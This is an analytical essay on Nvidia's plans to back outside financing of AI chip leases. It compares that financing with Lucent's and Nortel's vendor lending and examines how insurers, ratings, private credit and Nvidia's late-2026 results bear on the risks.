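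Thompson, in *the capex train keeps rolling*, thought that this kind of financing might sustain AI companies until their revenue caught up with their spending. He also thought it would widen the "blast radius" of a bubble for the sake of Nvidia's profit margins, because investors who seek safety would now have money at risk too.

Wang's other objection, that demand would depend more on credit conditions, applies to every platform deal, with or without Nvidia's support. He said this raised questions about "what we consider to be real demand". Demand that depends on credit can be real, just as a family that needs a mortgage really does want the house, but it can disappear quickly. A modest rise in interest rates probably wouldn't cause that, since two extra percentage points add only about 5% to the yearly debt payments in the $10 billion example. The greater danger is that lenders stop lending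 to AI companies altogether, as they did to many young telecoms companies in 2001.

### Lucent and Nortel

Critics of Nvidia often cite the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when new phone and internet companies were building networks faster than they could pay for them. Equipment makers competed for these companies' orders by lending them the money to buy the equipment. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* describes Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, as the largest of these manufacturers, with revenue of $38.3 billion, net income of $4.8 billion and 153,000 employees in 1999. Canada's Nortel was one of its main rivals.

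Lucent's head of North American customer finance said in 1998 that a supplier was usually "the lender of last resort" for start-up wireless companies, according to RCR Wireless' *VENDORS UNDER CONSTRAINTS TO FUND CARRIERS*. Many sales to these companies would presumably not have happened without the loans. Lucent's subsidised loans to established phone companies, which could have borrowed elsewhere, were closer to price cuts.

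By September 2000, Lucent had agreed to lend customers up to $6.7 billion and to guarantee up to $1.4 billion of their debt, according to figures from its annual filing that Redfield (2001) reproduced in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. eWeek reported Nortel's commitments, and the revenue figures come from Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter* and CNNMoney's *Nortel meets 4Q target* (2001).

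| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nortel, end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and guarantees promised to customers | $8.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Revenue for the year | $34.5 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Promises as a share of revenue | 23% | 14% |

Customers had not used most of this credit. Lucent had about $2.1 billion of loans and guarantees outstanding, or 6% of its revenue. Tunguz puts Nortel's outstanding loans at $1.4 billion, nearly 5% of its revenue, though his figure for its total commitments is lower, at $3.1 billion. Supplier loans therefore paid for a fairly small part of either company's sales.

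The figures did not alarm everyone. Redfield, an accountant, wrote in January 2001 that "things look okay here" and recommended Lucent's shares, which had already fallen 84% from their peak, to investors who could tolerate risk.

Many of the borrowers depended on selling shares or raising new loans. Jato, an internet provider with a $50 million credit line from Lucent, cancelled its stock-market listing after share prices fell in April 2000. eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* reports that Lucent refused to fund Jato's expansion from 14 markets to 50, and that Jato still closed within the year after other investors put in more money. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000, and the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

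Lucent set aside $2.2 billion in its 2001 financial year and $1.3 billion in 2002 to cover losses on unpaid bills and customer loans, then recovered a net $223 million in 2003. At the end of 2002, Nortel still had $1.12 billion of customer loans outstanding and expected to lose $824 million (74%) of that amount, according to Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K*.

These losses were smaller than the damage from falling sales. Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001) attributed customers' spending cuts to their slower growth and "reduced access to capital." Lucent recorded $11.4 billion of restructuring and related charges that year, about five times what it set aside for bad debts. Tech Monitor reported that Nortel lost $25.5 billion in the first nine months of 2001, including large write-downs of intangible assets. Lucent's revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion by 2006, partly because it sold or spun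 off businesses.

Lending to customers was one of several causes of Lucent's collapse, and it made the other problems worse. Lucent was also late with an important optical product, and the SEC, the American securities regulator, accused some of its staff of using undisclosed side agreements to win sales that Lucent then booked improperly.

### Is Nvidia in a stronger position?

Relative to annual revenue, Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did. Its guarantees for data-centre leases, mainly in Ohio, could cost it up to $108.5 billion, or 28% of a year's revenue at the July quarter's pace. Lucent's loans and guarantees came to 23%. Nvidia's share would rise to 38% if it included the $36 billion of capacity that the company has promised to rent from AI clouds.

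Nvidia can afford its promises much more easily than Lucent could. Nvidia's $108.5 billion is about five months' net income at its third-quarter rate. Lucent's $8.1 billion was more than a year and a half of profit, even at the 1999 peak.

| | Lucent, year to September 2000 | Nvidia, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 42% | 75% |
| Average time to collect payment | 102 days | 60 days |
| Cash | Spent $2.1 billion more than it brought in | Operations brought in $74.4 billion in six months |

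Lucent was also short of money when its customers began to fail. A Moody's analyst told Tech Monitor in 2001 that lending to customers was a bigger concern at Lucent than at its rivals, because the amount was greater and the company was under more financial strain. The conditions on Lucent's own bank loans included a limit on its losses, according to IT World Canada. Nvidia sold $20 billion of bonds in June 2026, but it had ended the previous year with $62.6 billion in cash and similar assets, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026).

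The platforms would also put Nvidia in a better position than Lucent was. Lucent was the lender, so it lost money as soon as a customer stopped paying. With an unsupported platform, Nvidia would already have been paid, and the platform's owners and lenders would take the loss.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in a single quarter, whereas Lucent's customers Jato and NETtel were small companies that never found enough customers of their own. But like them, OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. Its commitments are also enormous, so a few customer failures could matter more to Nvidia than dozens did to Lucent.

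The larger lesson from Lucent is that a supplier loses sales when lenders stop funding its customers. Outside lenders can protect Nvidia from bad debts, but it would still lose revenue if they stopped lending, even if it never paid a dollar on its guarantees. The platforms would give it more customers who depend on that lending.

### When Nvidia also owns part of the tenant

The plan most weakens the charge that Nvidia's own cash pays for its sales, because outside investors would pay for the equipment. Those investors would also bear the losses in a deal without Nvidia's support, but in a deal with it, Nvidia would take on some of the risk. The plan does little to show whether the sales would have happened anyway or whether users will pay enough. Nobody can really test the first question while chips are scarce, and a lab's rent payments don't show whether the money came from its users.

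Nvidia's own investments could fund some of the lease payments. Suppose Nvidia buys $5 billion of new shares in a lab, and a platform then buys $10 billion of Nvidia's equipment and leases it to that lab for $2.54 billion a year. The lab could use Nvidia's $5 billion to pay almost two years' rent. Lenders would receive every payment on time, even if the lab had no paying customers. Outside investors would have paid for the chips, as Nvidia promised, but Nvidia's cash would have been paying them back. If the lab then ran out of money, the platform would still owe $5.1 billion.

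Few labs would be that dependent on Nvidia, and OpenAI is a more realistic case. Nvidia supplied 27% of the $110 billion of investment that OpenAI announced in February. If OpenAI covered its third-quarter loss entirely from that money, about 14 cents of each dollar it spent came from Nvidia, 38 cents from other investors and 48 cents from users. On a yearly rent of $2.54 billion, Nvidia's share would be about $360 million. That would make the deal partly circular, though most of the rent would come from other sources.

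The Federal Reserve drew attention to this combination in November. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Fed's *Financial Stability Report*, reports the Fed's finding that chip makers often guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral. They and the largest cloud companies also often invest in the same borrowers, which creates a "circular financing" dynamic and may leave these companies much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at Nvidia and six other large companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. That total is an undiscounted maximum, and much of it is unrelated to circular deals.

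Nvidia would have a strong reason to keep a tenant going if it sold the chips, guaranteed part of their later value and owned shares in the tenant. It might buy more shares in a struggling AI lab that rents the chips, to protect its earlier investment and avoid a payment on its guarantee. Lenders would welcome the money, but it would make the lab look healthier than it was. They can guard against this by asking each tenant how much of its cash comes from users and how much from Nvidia. Nvidia's shareholders would find it harder to check, because the company's accounts do not show how much it has invested in each lab.

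## Insurers, pension funds and private credit as lenders

The outside investors in Nvidia's plan would mostly be lending other people's savings. Roytburg expected firms such as Apollo and KKR to place much of the debt with insurers and retirement funds, whose clients usually want reliable income more than a high return. Lending to AI labs can suit those clients, as long as the debt is about as safe as its credit rating implies.

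### From an annuity to a chip lease

Suppose a saver pays Athene $100,000 for an annuity, a contract in which an insurer takes a lump sum and guarantees a return or an income for life. This one guarantees 5% a year for five years. Apollo, which has owned Athene since 2022, invests the money. If it buys ordinary corporate bonds paying 5.5%, Athene earns $5,500 a year, owes the saver $5,000 and has $500 left for costs, losses and profit. If Apollo lends the money at 7% to a special-purpose vehicle that leases out chips, Athene has $2,000 left.

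The vehicle spends the $100,000 on Nvidia's equipment, an AI lab rents it, and the rent pays Athene's interest. The saver doesn't own this debt. If the lab stops paying, Athene still owes the saver the full 5%, and Athene's owners take the first loss. The saver loses money only if Athene fails.

KKR has a similar arrangement with Global Atlantic, which it has wholly owned since 2024. Global Atlantic also takes on policies that other insurers sold, so people can depend on KKR's investments without having chosen either company. Members of company pension plans can also end up depending on an insurer's investments without having chosen the insurer. In 2023, for example, AT&T transferred about $8 billion of pension obligations to Athene.

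Owning an insurer gives Apollo or KKR a steady supply of money to lend, and a reason to lend it carefully, since the firm bears the insurer's losses. But a firm that arranges a loan and places it with its own insurer is on both sides of the deal. In *How State Insurance Regulators are Responding to Growth in CLOs* (2026), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state insurance regulators, lists such "affiliated asset manager arrangements" among the issues behind recent headlines about private credit.

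Strong annuity sales have given insurers more to invest. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) puts their holdings of private, hard-to-sell bonds at $807 billion in 2025. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now private placements, which companies sell directly to a few investors, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026).

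Insurers prefer debt that lasts as long as their obligations to policyholders. An insurer that owes someone an income for 25 years but holds bonds that repay in five must reinvest the money at whatever rate is then available. A five-year chip lease is therefore a better match for a five-year annuity than for a lifetime income. Pension funds also have long obligations and face the same problem, and many have high return targets. American public pension funds typically assume they will earn a little under 7% a year, so a bond that pays 7% is attractive to them if it really is low-risk.

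### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

An insurer must hold capital, meaning money beyond what it owes policyholders, to absorb losses on its investments. Riskier debt requires more capital, and American regulators mostly use credit ratings to measure that risk. The charges for rated bonds in the table below are the basic ones that the NAIC adopted for life insurers in 2021, before adjustments for tax and for how widely an insurer spreads its money. The NAIC raised the charge in the last row to 45% in a separate, later change.

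| Type of debt | Basic charge | Capital needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rated A | 0.8% | $8 million |
| Rated BBB | 1.5% | $15 million |
| Rated BB | 4.5% | $45 million |
| Rated B | 9.5% | $95 million |
| Last layer of a bundle of company loans | 45% | $450 million |

The capital charge triples from BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating, to BB. An insurer that buys BB debt has to earn enough extra interest to cover both the additional capital and the higher risk of default.

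Most of the ratings on data-centre projects are private, and insurers file them with the NAIC. Citing a Financial Times story, Lucas (2026) reported in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that the NAIC has been reviewing whether the ratings are justified. Its staff are looking at how creditworthy the tenants are, how easily they can leave their leases, and whether the builders have a history of delays and overspending. Many of the projects had investment-grade ratings before construction was finished.

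Since January 2026, the NAIC has been able to overrule a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, or steps on the rating scale. If an agency rated a chip loan A- and the NAIC's staff thought it deserved BBB-, exactly three notches lower, the rating would stand. The insurer would then hold less than half the capital that a BBB- rating would require.

### Splitting the debt to raise its rating

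A finance firm can create highly rated debt from a risky lease by splitting a financing vehicle's borrowing into senior and junior layers, because junior lenders take losses before senior ones.

In the earlier $10 billion example, rent after costs could fall 23% before it no longer covered payments on all the debt. If $6 billion of the $8 billion of debt is senior, rent after costs could fall 42% before it no longer covered the senior payments. If an agency rated the undivided debt BB+, one notch below investment grade, and the senior layer A-, an insurer buying $6 billion would need about $189 million of capital for the undivided debt but only $61 million for the senior layer.

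The rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ based on selected company data, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Anthropic's proposed $60 billion chip financing would have $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. The junior debt, 30% of the total, and any equity in the vehicle would take losses before the senior lenders did.

Senior debt is much better protected against a moderate loss than against a severe one. Suppose the lab fails after two years, when the vehicle in the $10 billion example owes $3.84 billion to senior lenders and $1.28 billion to junior ones. If the equipment sells for $4 billion, the senior lenders are repaid in full. If it sells for $1 billion, they lose 74% of what they are owed. A high rating on the senior layer therefore depends on the chips keeping some value in the same conditions that made the lab fail.

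Someone also has to hold the riskiest layer. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act generally required firms that turn loans into bonds to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that they would lose money if the loans were bad. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) reports that SEC staff agreed in an August 2026 letter that data-centre securitisations fell outside this rule. Lawyers expected the firms behind such deals to hold less equity as a result. The letter has no legal force, and investors can still insist that these firms keep a stake.

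Like AI companies, some private-equity funds that are short of cash shape their debt to suit insurers, according to *Buyout firms are slicing their debt* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers can also invest in a loan fund by buying rated notes from a feeder, a vehicle that passes the money on to the fund. These notes carry a bond's capital charge, which is lower than the charge for a stake in a fund. Moody's warned that the notes save capital but carry untested credit risk, according to *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026).

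### How agencies rate debt secured on chips

A rating agency must identify what will repay a debt before it can judge how safe the debt is. KBRA (2026) distinguishes three main sources of repayment: the income of a separate project, a lease together with the equipment's residual value, and a promise by the tenant or a supporter. Two financing vehicles with identical equipment can therefore have very different ratings. Communications Today reported that the Broadcom-backed debt for Anthropic's equipment had private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. Banks bought the safest layer, worth $6 billion, at one percentage point over the rate on US government bonds.

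Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, pointed to a four-notch gap between the ratings of CoreWeave's March and May loans, although the gap was five notches on Moody's scale. He concluded that the contract is the main security for such debt and the chips are a supplement. His view fits a later $1 billion chip loan for Lambda, an AI cloud serving two investment-grade customers. Moody's and DBRS gave that loan investment-grade ratings of Baa1 and A (low) in October 2026. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, described the loan, which costs 6.78% a year, as designed for insurers.

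That method works well while the contract lasts. To assess what could happen afterwards, KBRA considers whether the same customer might extend the contract, how easily the owner could find another customer, and what it would cost to switch or to replace the chips. These factors bear on whether customers would still pay an attractive price for the capacity, which is harder to determine than whether the chips still run. KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* adds the cost of power and whether a new operator could take over.

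The rating agencies disagree even about buildings, where they have more experience. GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* described a $1.4 billion bond sale by CloudHQ, a data-centre company. Moody's and Fitch gave one part of it their highest rating, AAA or its equivalent. S&P's method caps such bonds at A+, and none of the 70 it rated between 2020 and 2025 got more than A. One reason for caution is that generators and cooling systems can lose a lot of value during a bond's life and lack a well-established resale market, as S&P Global's *RFC Process Summary* (2024) noted.

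A borrower usually pays for its own rating and can choose among agencies, so it has reason to prefer the most generous. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cited a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once the two AI companies listed their shares. It likened this to agencies' overrating of subprime mortgage bonds before 2008, but argued that the agencies could not claim ignorance this time because so many people had pointed out the risks.

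### Is compute an infrastructure asset?

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, called the company's compute "an investable infrastructure asset" in a post quoted by Brush and colleagues. Lenders have financed aircraft, toll roads and power plants for decades, and comparing compute with the features that made those assets suitable gives some idea of how far compute falls short. The ranges below are typical.

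| | Aircraft | Toll roads | Gas power plants | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | About 25 years | Many decades | 30–40 years | Perhaps 5–10 years |
| Usual contract | Leases of 5–12 years | Concessions of 30–99 years | Power contracts of 10–20 years, or sales at market prices | Leases and rentals of 3–6 years |
| Resale market | Active and worldwide | Few sales, but large funds compete for them | Owners often sell whole plants | Thin, with no large forced sale so far |
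| Standard documents | An international treaty covers repossession | Governments set terms for each road | Well-established contract forms | Parties negotiate each deal |
| Default record | Several deep airline slumps | Some bankruptcies after poor traffic forecasts | A wave of bankruptcies in the early 2000s | Three years of loans and no slump |

Aircraft are the closest comparison because lenders can also repossess them and lease them to someone else. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 gives lenders agreed rights to repossess a plane in the countries that have joined it. A new airline can fly the plane elsewhere, whereas racks of chips need another site with enough power and cooling. Even aircraft lenders sometimes fail to recover their property, as in 2022, when hundreds of foreign-owned planes were stuck in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

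Nvidia also replaces its products far more often than aircraft makers do. A new generation of airliner arrives every couple of decades and might use 15–20% less fuel, so airlines keep flying older planes.

Lenders to a toll road can wait for its value to recover. The company that ran the Indiana Toll Road went bankrupt in 2014 because traffic had fallen short of its forecasts and it owed too much. Drivers kept paying tolls, and in 2015 an Australian investor, IFM, bought the remaining 66 years of the concession for $5.7 billion, compared with the $3.8 billion the original owners had paid for 75 years. A chip's value cannot recover in this way, because a slump of three or four years would use up much of its earning life.

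The most useful warning comes from American power companies, which built too many gas plants around 2000. Electricity prices fell, and several owners went bankrupt. Most of the plants survived under new owners, and many were still running twenty years later, when demand had caught up. If companies overbuild compute, demand may well catch up too, but newer chips will probably meet it.

The claim is more convincing for the building. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* argues that a well-located data centre with scarce power can remain valuable for decades, while the chips inside may lose their economic relevance much sooner. But the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that a data centre could also become outdated quickly if it could not support the latest chips.

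Chips could still become standard collateral, even though they wear out or go out of date sooner than a toll road. Lenders finance trucks and computers, which have the same problem, by lending less than the purchase price and requiring quick repayment. Lending against chips seems closer to this equipment finance, although the sums are far larger and a few customers account for much of the borrowing.

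### Long debts and short-lived equipment

Most AI debt so far has a term of more than ten years, according to the July report, because the largest groups of bond investors want long-term debt. Most of it paid for buildings. Bonds secured on data centres often don't legally have to be repaid for 30 or 35 years, though borrowers usually expect to refinance them sooner. Debt of that length would be dangerous if it had paid for chips that earn money for five to ten years.

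The table shows how much of an $8 billion loan at 7% would remain unpaid if the vehicle repaid it in equal yearly payments over different periods.

| Repayment period | Yearly payment | Debt left after 5 years | Debt left after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.95 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 7 years | $1.48 billion | $2.68 billion | $0 |
| 10 years | $1.14 billion | $4.67 billion | $2.99 billion |
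| 20 years | $0.76 billion | $6.88 billion | $6.31 billion |

With a 20-year loan, the vehicle would still owe 79% of the principal after seven years, when chips bought at the start might be earning very little. A five-year loan avoids this problem but requires payments more than two and a half times as large. A customer without an investment-grade rating may be unable to afford them, which is partly why Nvidia has offered residual-value support.

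Fast repayment also makes the debt less attractive to some of the investors the plan needs. The Bank of England noted that loans short enough to match a chip's life would be shorter than most credit investors prefer, and that this might make it harder to raise enough money. A finance firm could fund a new set of chips as each loan ends. An insurer could then keep its money invested for decades, but it would have to assess new chips, and perhaps a new tenant, every few years.

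### How large $500 billion is

Whether investors can absorb $500 billion depends on which pool of money one compares it with.

| Measure | Size | $500 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments of all US insurers, end of 2025 | $9.6 trillion | 5% |
| Private credit, on a common estimate | About $2 trillion | 25% |
| US insurers' private credit | $1.2 trillion | 42% |
| Money needed for AI chips over five years | Over $2 trillion | Up to 25% |
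| AI bonds from the largest cloud companies in 2026 | Over $305 billion | About 160% |

*U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion* (Wong and Vento, 2026) gives the figure for insurers' total investments, and *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the one for their private credit. The estimate for chips is from JP Morgan, and the Bank of England cited it in July. Insurers have enough money in total, but they would have to move a lot of it to supply most of the $500 billion through private loans.

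Goldman Sachs has estimated that AI-related financing makes up nearly a quarter of gross US investment-grade bond issuance, which is the total sold before subtracting repayments. The Bank of England's figure of around 8% is much lower because it counts only the largest cloud companies. It also appears to include bonds from outside America, since it implies a total market of about $3.8 trillion a year. In the US dollar market alone, the same companies had sold over 15% of new investment-grade debt by early May.

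AI has become a larger part of riskier lending too. According to the July report, AI companies accounted for 41% of new American high-yield bonds (those rated below investment grade), excluding bonds that refinanced old debt. The report also cited an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

The platforms would also have to compete for investors. Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026) reported a Bank of America estimate that Broadcom's chip-financing vehicle could owe $370 billion of senior debt by the middle of 2029, with about $150 billion of new debt in 2027. If Nvidia's platforms raised $100 billion in the same year, the two chip makers' customers would need $250 billion, nearly as much as the largest cloud companies were expected to borrow through AI bonds in 2026. Investors might want higher interest rates to take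 on that much similar debt.

### Yield for savers who want safety

Larry Fink of BlackRock told CNBC that the deals would offer "high credit quality" and attractive yields to investors who are "overinvested in equities". There is some evidence that investors can get both. The bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus were rated only one notch below Meta's own and paid 1.1 percentage points more than Meta's long-dated bonds, or an extra $11 million a year on a $1 billion investment.

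Investors might earn that extra interest because the debt is complicated and hard to sell. A pension fund that doesn't need its money for twenty years can sensibly accept both drawbacks. But some of the extra interest may compensate for a risk that the rating doesn't reflect, and only a downturn would show how much. The debt's quality would also vary from deal to deal, since Nvidia set up the plan partly for customers below investment grade.

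Moving from shares to this debt would spread an investor's risk less than Fink suggests. According to the Bank of England, AI companies made up around half the value of the S&P 500, America's main share index, in mid-2026. A saver who sold an index fund to buy chip-backed bonds would have a claim that ranks ahead of shareholders' but would still depend on AI.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery, quoted by Roytburg, said it was "a completely new nerve-racking thing to bring safety-seeking assets to bear". Venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail, but annuity buyers have usually accepted a lower return to avoid that risk. Losses to annuity buyers would probably do more political and economic damage than equal losses to shareholders.

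Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, expects the money to come more directly from savers in the long term, according to Roytburg. Finance firms would open ordinary retirement accounts to more private investments, collect "a gazillion dollars" for funds that make private loans or own infrastructure, and spend it on data centres. With an annuity from an insurer such as Athene, the insurer's capital helps protect the saver from bad loans, whereas a fund in a retirement account passes any loss straight to the saver. Such a fund can also struggle to repay many savers at once, because it can't easily sell private loans.

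### How losses could spread

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warned that deepening connections within the financial system made stress in one part increasingly likely to spread to another. Morningstar reported the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The financing is hard to follow partly because special-purpose vehicles often borrow the money, while leases and guarantees leave much of the risk with other companies. IFR reported that Moody's had similarly complained about leases that tenants can renew or leave, because US accounting rules let a company omit a residual-value guarantee until it will probably have to pay.

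For an insurer, the first danger is that many of these loans could fail together. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, and holds $5 billion of chip-backed debt rated BBB. The basic capital charge on that debt is about $76 million. If the debt lost 30% of its value in a glut of compute, the insurer would lose $1.5 billion, about twenty times the charge and almost a fifth of its capital. The charges are based on the history of ordinary corporate bonds, which seldom default all at once, whereas chip-backed loans share a few large tenants and the same kind of collateral.

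A weakened insurer might have to sell its other bonds to pay customers withdrawing money, which would lower bond prices for other investors too. Outsiders could find it hard to tell how weak the insurer was. Berry's *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (2026) described how life insurers have moved long-term promises to policyholders into offshore reinsurers (companies that take over some of another insurer's obligations for a fee) and subsidiaries, where state regulators may see less of what backs those promises.

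If an insurer failed, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders, usually up to $250,000 for an annuity. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) argued that this protection amounts to a bailout already in place for private-credit firms that own insurers. Other insurers pay for these funds, and many states let them recover some of the cost through lower taxes, so taxpayers could bear part of it. The argument depends on an insurer failing, which would probably take much more than a few bad chip loans.

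Banks are also passing risk to insurers. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) reported that Barclays was looking to buy protection against default on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. This would reduce the bank's losses if borrowers defaulted, as long as the insurers could pay. The companies that sell such protection are often different from those that sell annuities, but an insurance group could do both and be exposed to the same data centres twice.

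Losses could also affect people with no AI investments by making borrowing more expensive. In July, Bank of England staff modelled a 45% fall in American share prices over six quarters, with interest margins on company debt rising by 3.5 percentage points. In this scenario, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because of more expensive credit. British banks had coped with worse scenarios in earlier stress tests. According to the November report, sharp swings in AI shares had so far had little effect on other markets.

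American regulators have begun to address insurers' part of the problem. From their 2026 accounts onward, insurers must disclose more about their private placements, including the ratings and how they valued them. The NAIC has also tightened its tests of whether insurers' assets, including those held by offshore reinsurers, will cover their obligations. In Britain, the Bank of England was already stress testing private markets and was considering a similar test for AI, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

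## What was signed and disclosed from September to December 2026

In August the six firms had signed only memorandums, and Bloomberg's unnamed source expected the first deals within months. Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 25 October is the first place to look for progress, but the company missed the 4 December filing deadline. Its main results, published on 17 November, showed higher profits and much larger commitments to suppliers.

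### The third-quarter results

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, just over twice the figure a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Some of the figures below come from Wraight's *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (2026), and the July payout to shareholders comes from Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*. The October collection time is an estimate based on revenue and unpaid bills.

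| | Quarter to 26 July | Quarter to 25 October |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Operating income | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Net income | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Free cash flow | $21.3 billion | $43.8 billion |
| Dividends and share buybacks | Nearly $26 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Unpaid customer bills | $63.1 billion | $81.0 billion |
| Average time to collect payment | 60 days | About 64 days |

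Operating income rose 22%, but net income rose only 9%. Smaller gains on Nvidia's shares in other companies may explain much of the gap, because those gains count towards net income but not operating income. Technopolis News reported net income of $64.9 billion, which appears to be Nvidia's adjusted figure, excluding certain items.

Customers again took longer to pay. If they had paid in 45 days, the average in April, they would have owed Nvidia about $57 billion at the end of October. They owed about $24 billion more than that, so Nvidia was extending that much extra credit, up from about $15 billion in July. Timing may account for part of the increase. Nvidia sold $20 billion of its new Vera Rubin systems during the quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If it shipped most of them in the last few weeks, many of those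 bills would not yet have been due.

Nvidia's free cash flow doubled, and the company had $15.7 billion left for investments and other uses after dividends and buybacks. In the July quarter, it had paid shareholders more than its free cash flow. In September, the board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, with no end date.

Nvidia can stop buying back its shares at any time, which gives some reassurance to lenders who rely on its guarantees. At the October quarter's rate, a year without buybacks or dividends would free up about $112 billion, slightly more than the $108.5 billion maximum it could owe under its guarantees as of August. But that assumes its cash flow holds up in a slump, when claims would be most likely.

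For the quarter to January, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, with no sales of data-centre chips to China. That is 12% more than in the October quarter, but Wraight noted that the January quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The small rise may reflect limited supply rather than weaker demand, since Kress said in August that she expected a supply shortage to limit sales until January 2028.

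Kress also raised the growth forecast for the following financial year from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If Nvidia meets its January forecast, its revenue this year will be about $425 billion, so the extra five percentage points would add roughly $21 billion the following year. The new forecast is still well below the doubling that customers' plans implied in August.

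Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter. On $130 billion of revenue, that would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion. Residual-value support would also take up slightly more of the profit on a sale. In the earlier $10 billion example, paying the full $2.5 billion would take about 35% of Nvidia's gross profit instead of a third.

### New chips and the collateral

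Kress estimates $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, so the first $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems would fill about half a gigawatt of capacity. Wraight lists CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the customers already running the systems.

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies put the systems into use in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. If AI clouds can do the same, lenders will benefit, because a customer usually starts paying only once the equipment works. CoreWeave had to renegotiate the covenants on its loan for OpenAI's equipment after an apparently slow delivery.

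The same pace of development is worse for anyone who depends on what the equipment will be worth later. Kerravala wrote that Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another design, Feynman, in 2028. A five-year lease on Vera Rubin systems that began in late 2026 would end in late 2031, three years after Feynman's planned release.

### Larger promises to suppliers

Shilov reported that Nvidia's commitments had reached $390 billion, up from the $279 billion it had promised suppliers a quarter earlier. The $111 billion increase is almost as large as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Kress said the supply agreements run through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

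Nvidia spent about $29 billion making its products in the October quarter. At that rate, its $390 billion in commitments would equal more than three years of production costs, which shows how much growth the company is counting on. The table uses a gross margin of 71.5% and assumes Nvidia would spend all of the commitments on production, which is only roughly true.

| Nvidia's sales in the next financial year | Yearly production cost | How long $390 billion would last |
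|---|---|---|
| Grow 75%, as forecast | About $211 billion | 1.8 years |
| Stay at the January quarter's weekly rate | About $138 billion | 2.8 years |

If sales stopped growing, Nvidia could have to pay for chip parts it no longer needed. It could probably delay or renegotiate some orders, but suppliers that had built factories to fill them would have little reason to let it cancel cheaply. Nvidia already held $39.7 billion of inventory at the end of October, up from $21.4 billion in January.

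These commitments make Nvidia more dependent on its customers' ability to borrow. If an AI cloud lost its financing, it would cancel its orders, but Nvidia would still owe its suppliers. Outside money from the platforms would help Nvidia use the parts it has already agreed to buy. The commitments also give Nvidia a stronger reason to offer residual-value support when lenders hesitate.

### Conditions on the guarantees

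Press reports in November put Nvidia's guarantees at about $118 billion, up from $108.5 billion in August. The August total was made up of $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centres and $3.5 billion for AI clouds' leases. Nvidia also has an option to back another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio, but using all of it would add about $94 billion at the original rate, far more than the $9.5 billion increase. The increase may come from more guarantees for AI clouds' leases, and the late quarterly report should show whether it does.

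Shilov put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which would leave $150 billion for customers after $390 billion for suppliers. In August, Nvidia's guarantees and its agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds totaled $144.5 billion. If Shilov's total covers the same kinds of customer support, Nvidia's commitments to customers grew far more slowly than those to suppliers.

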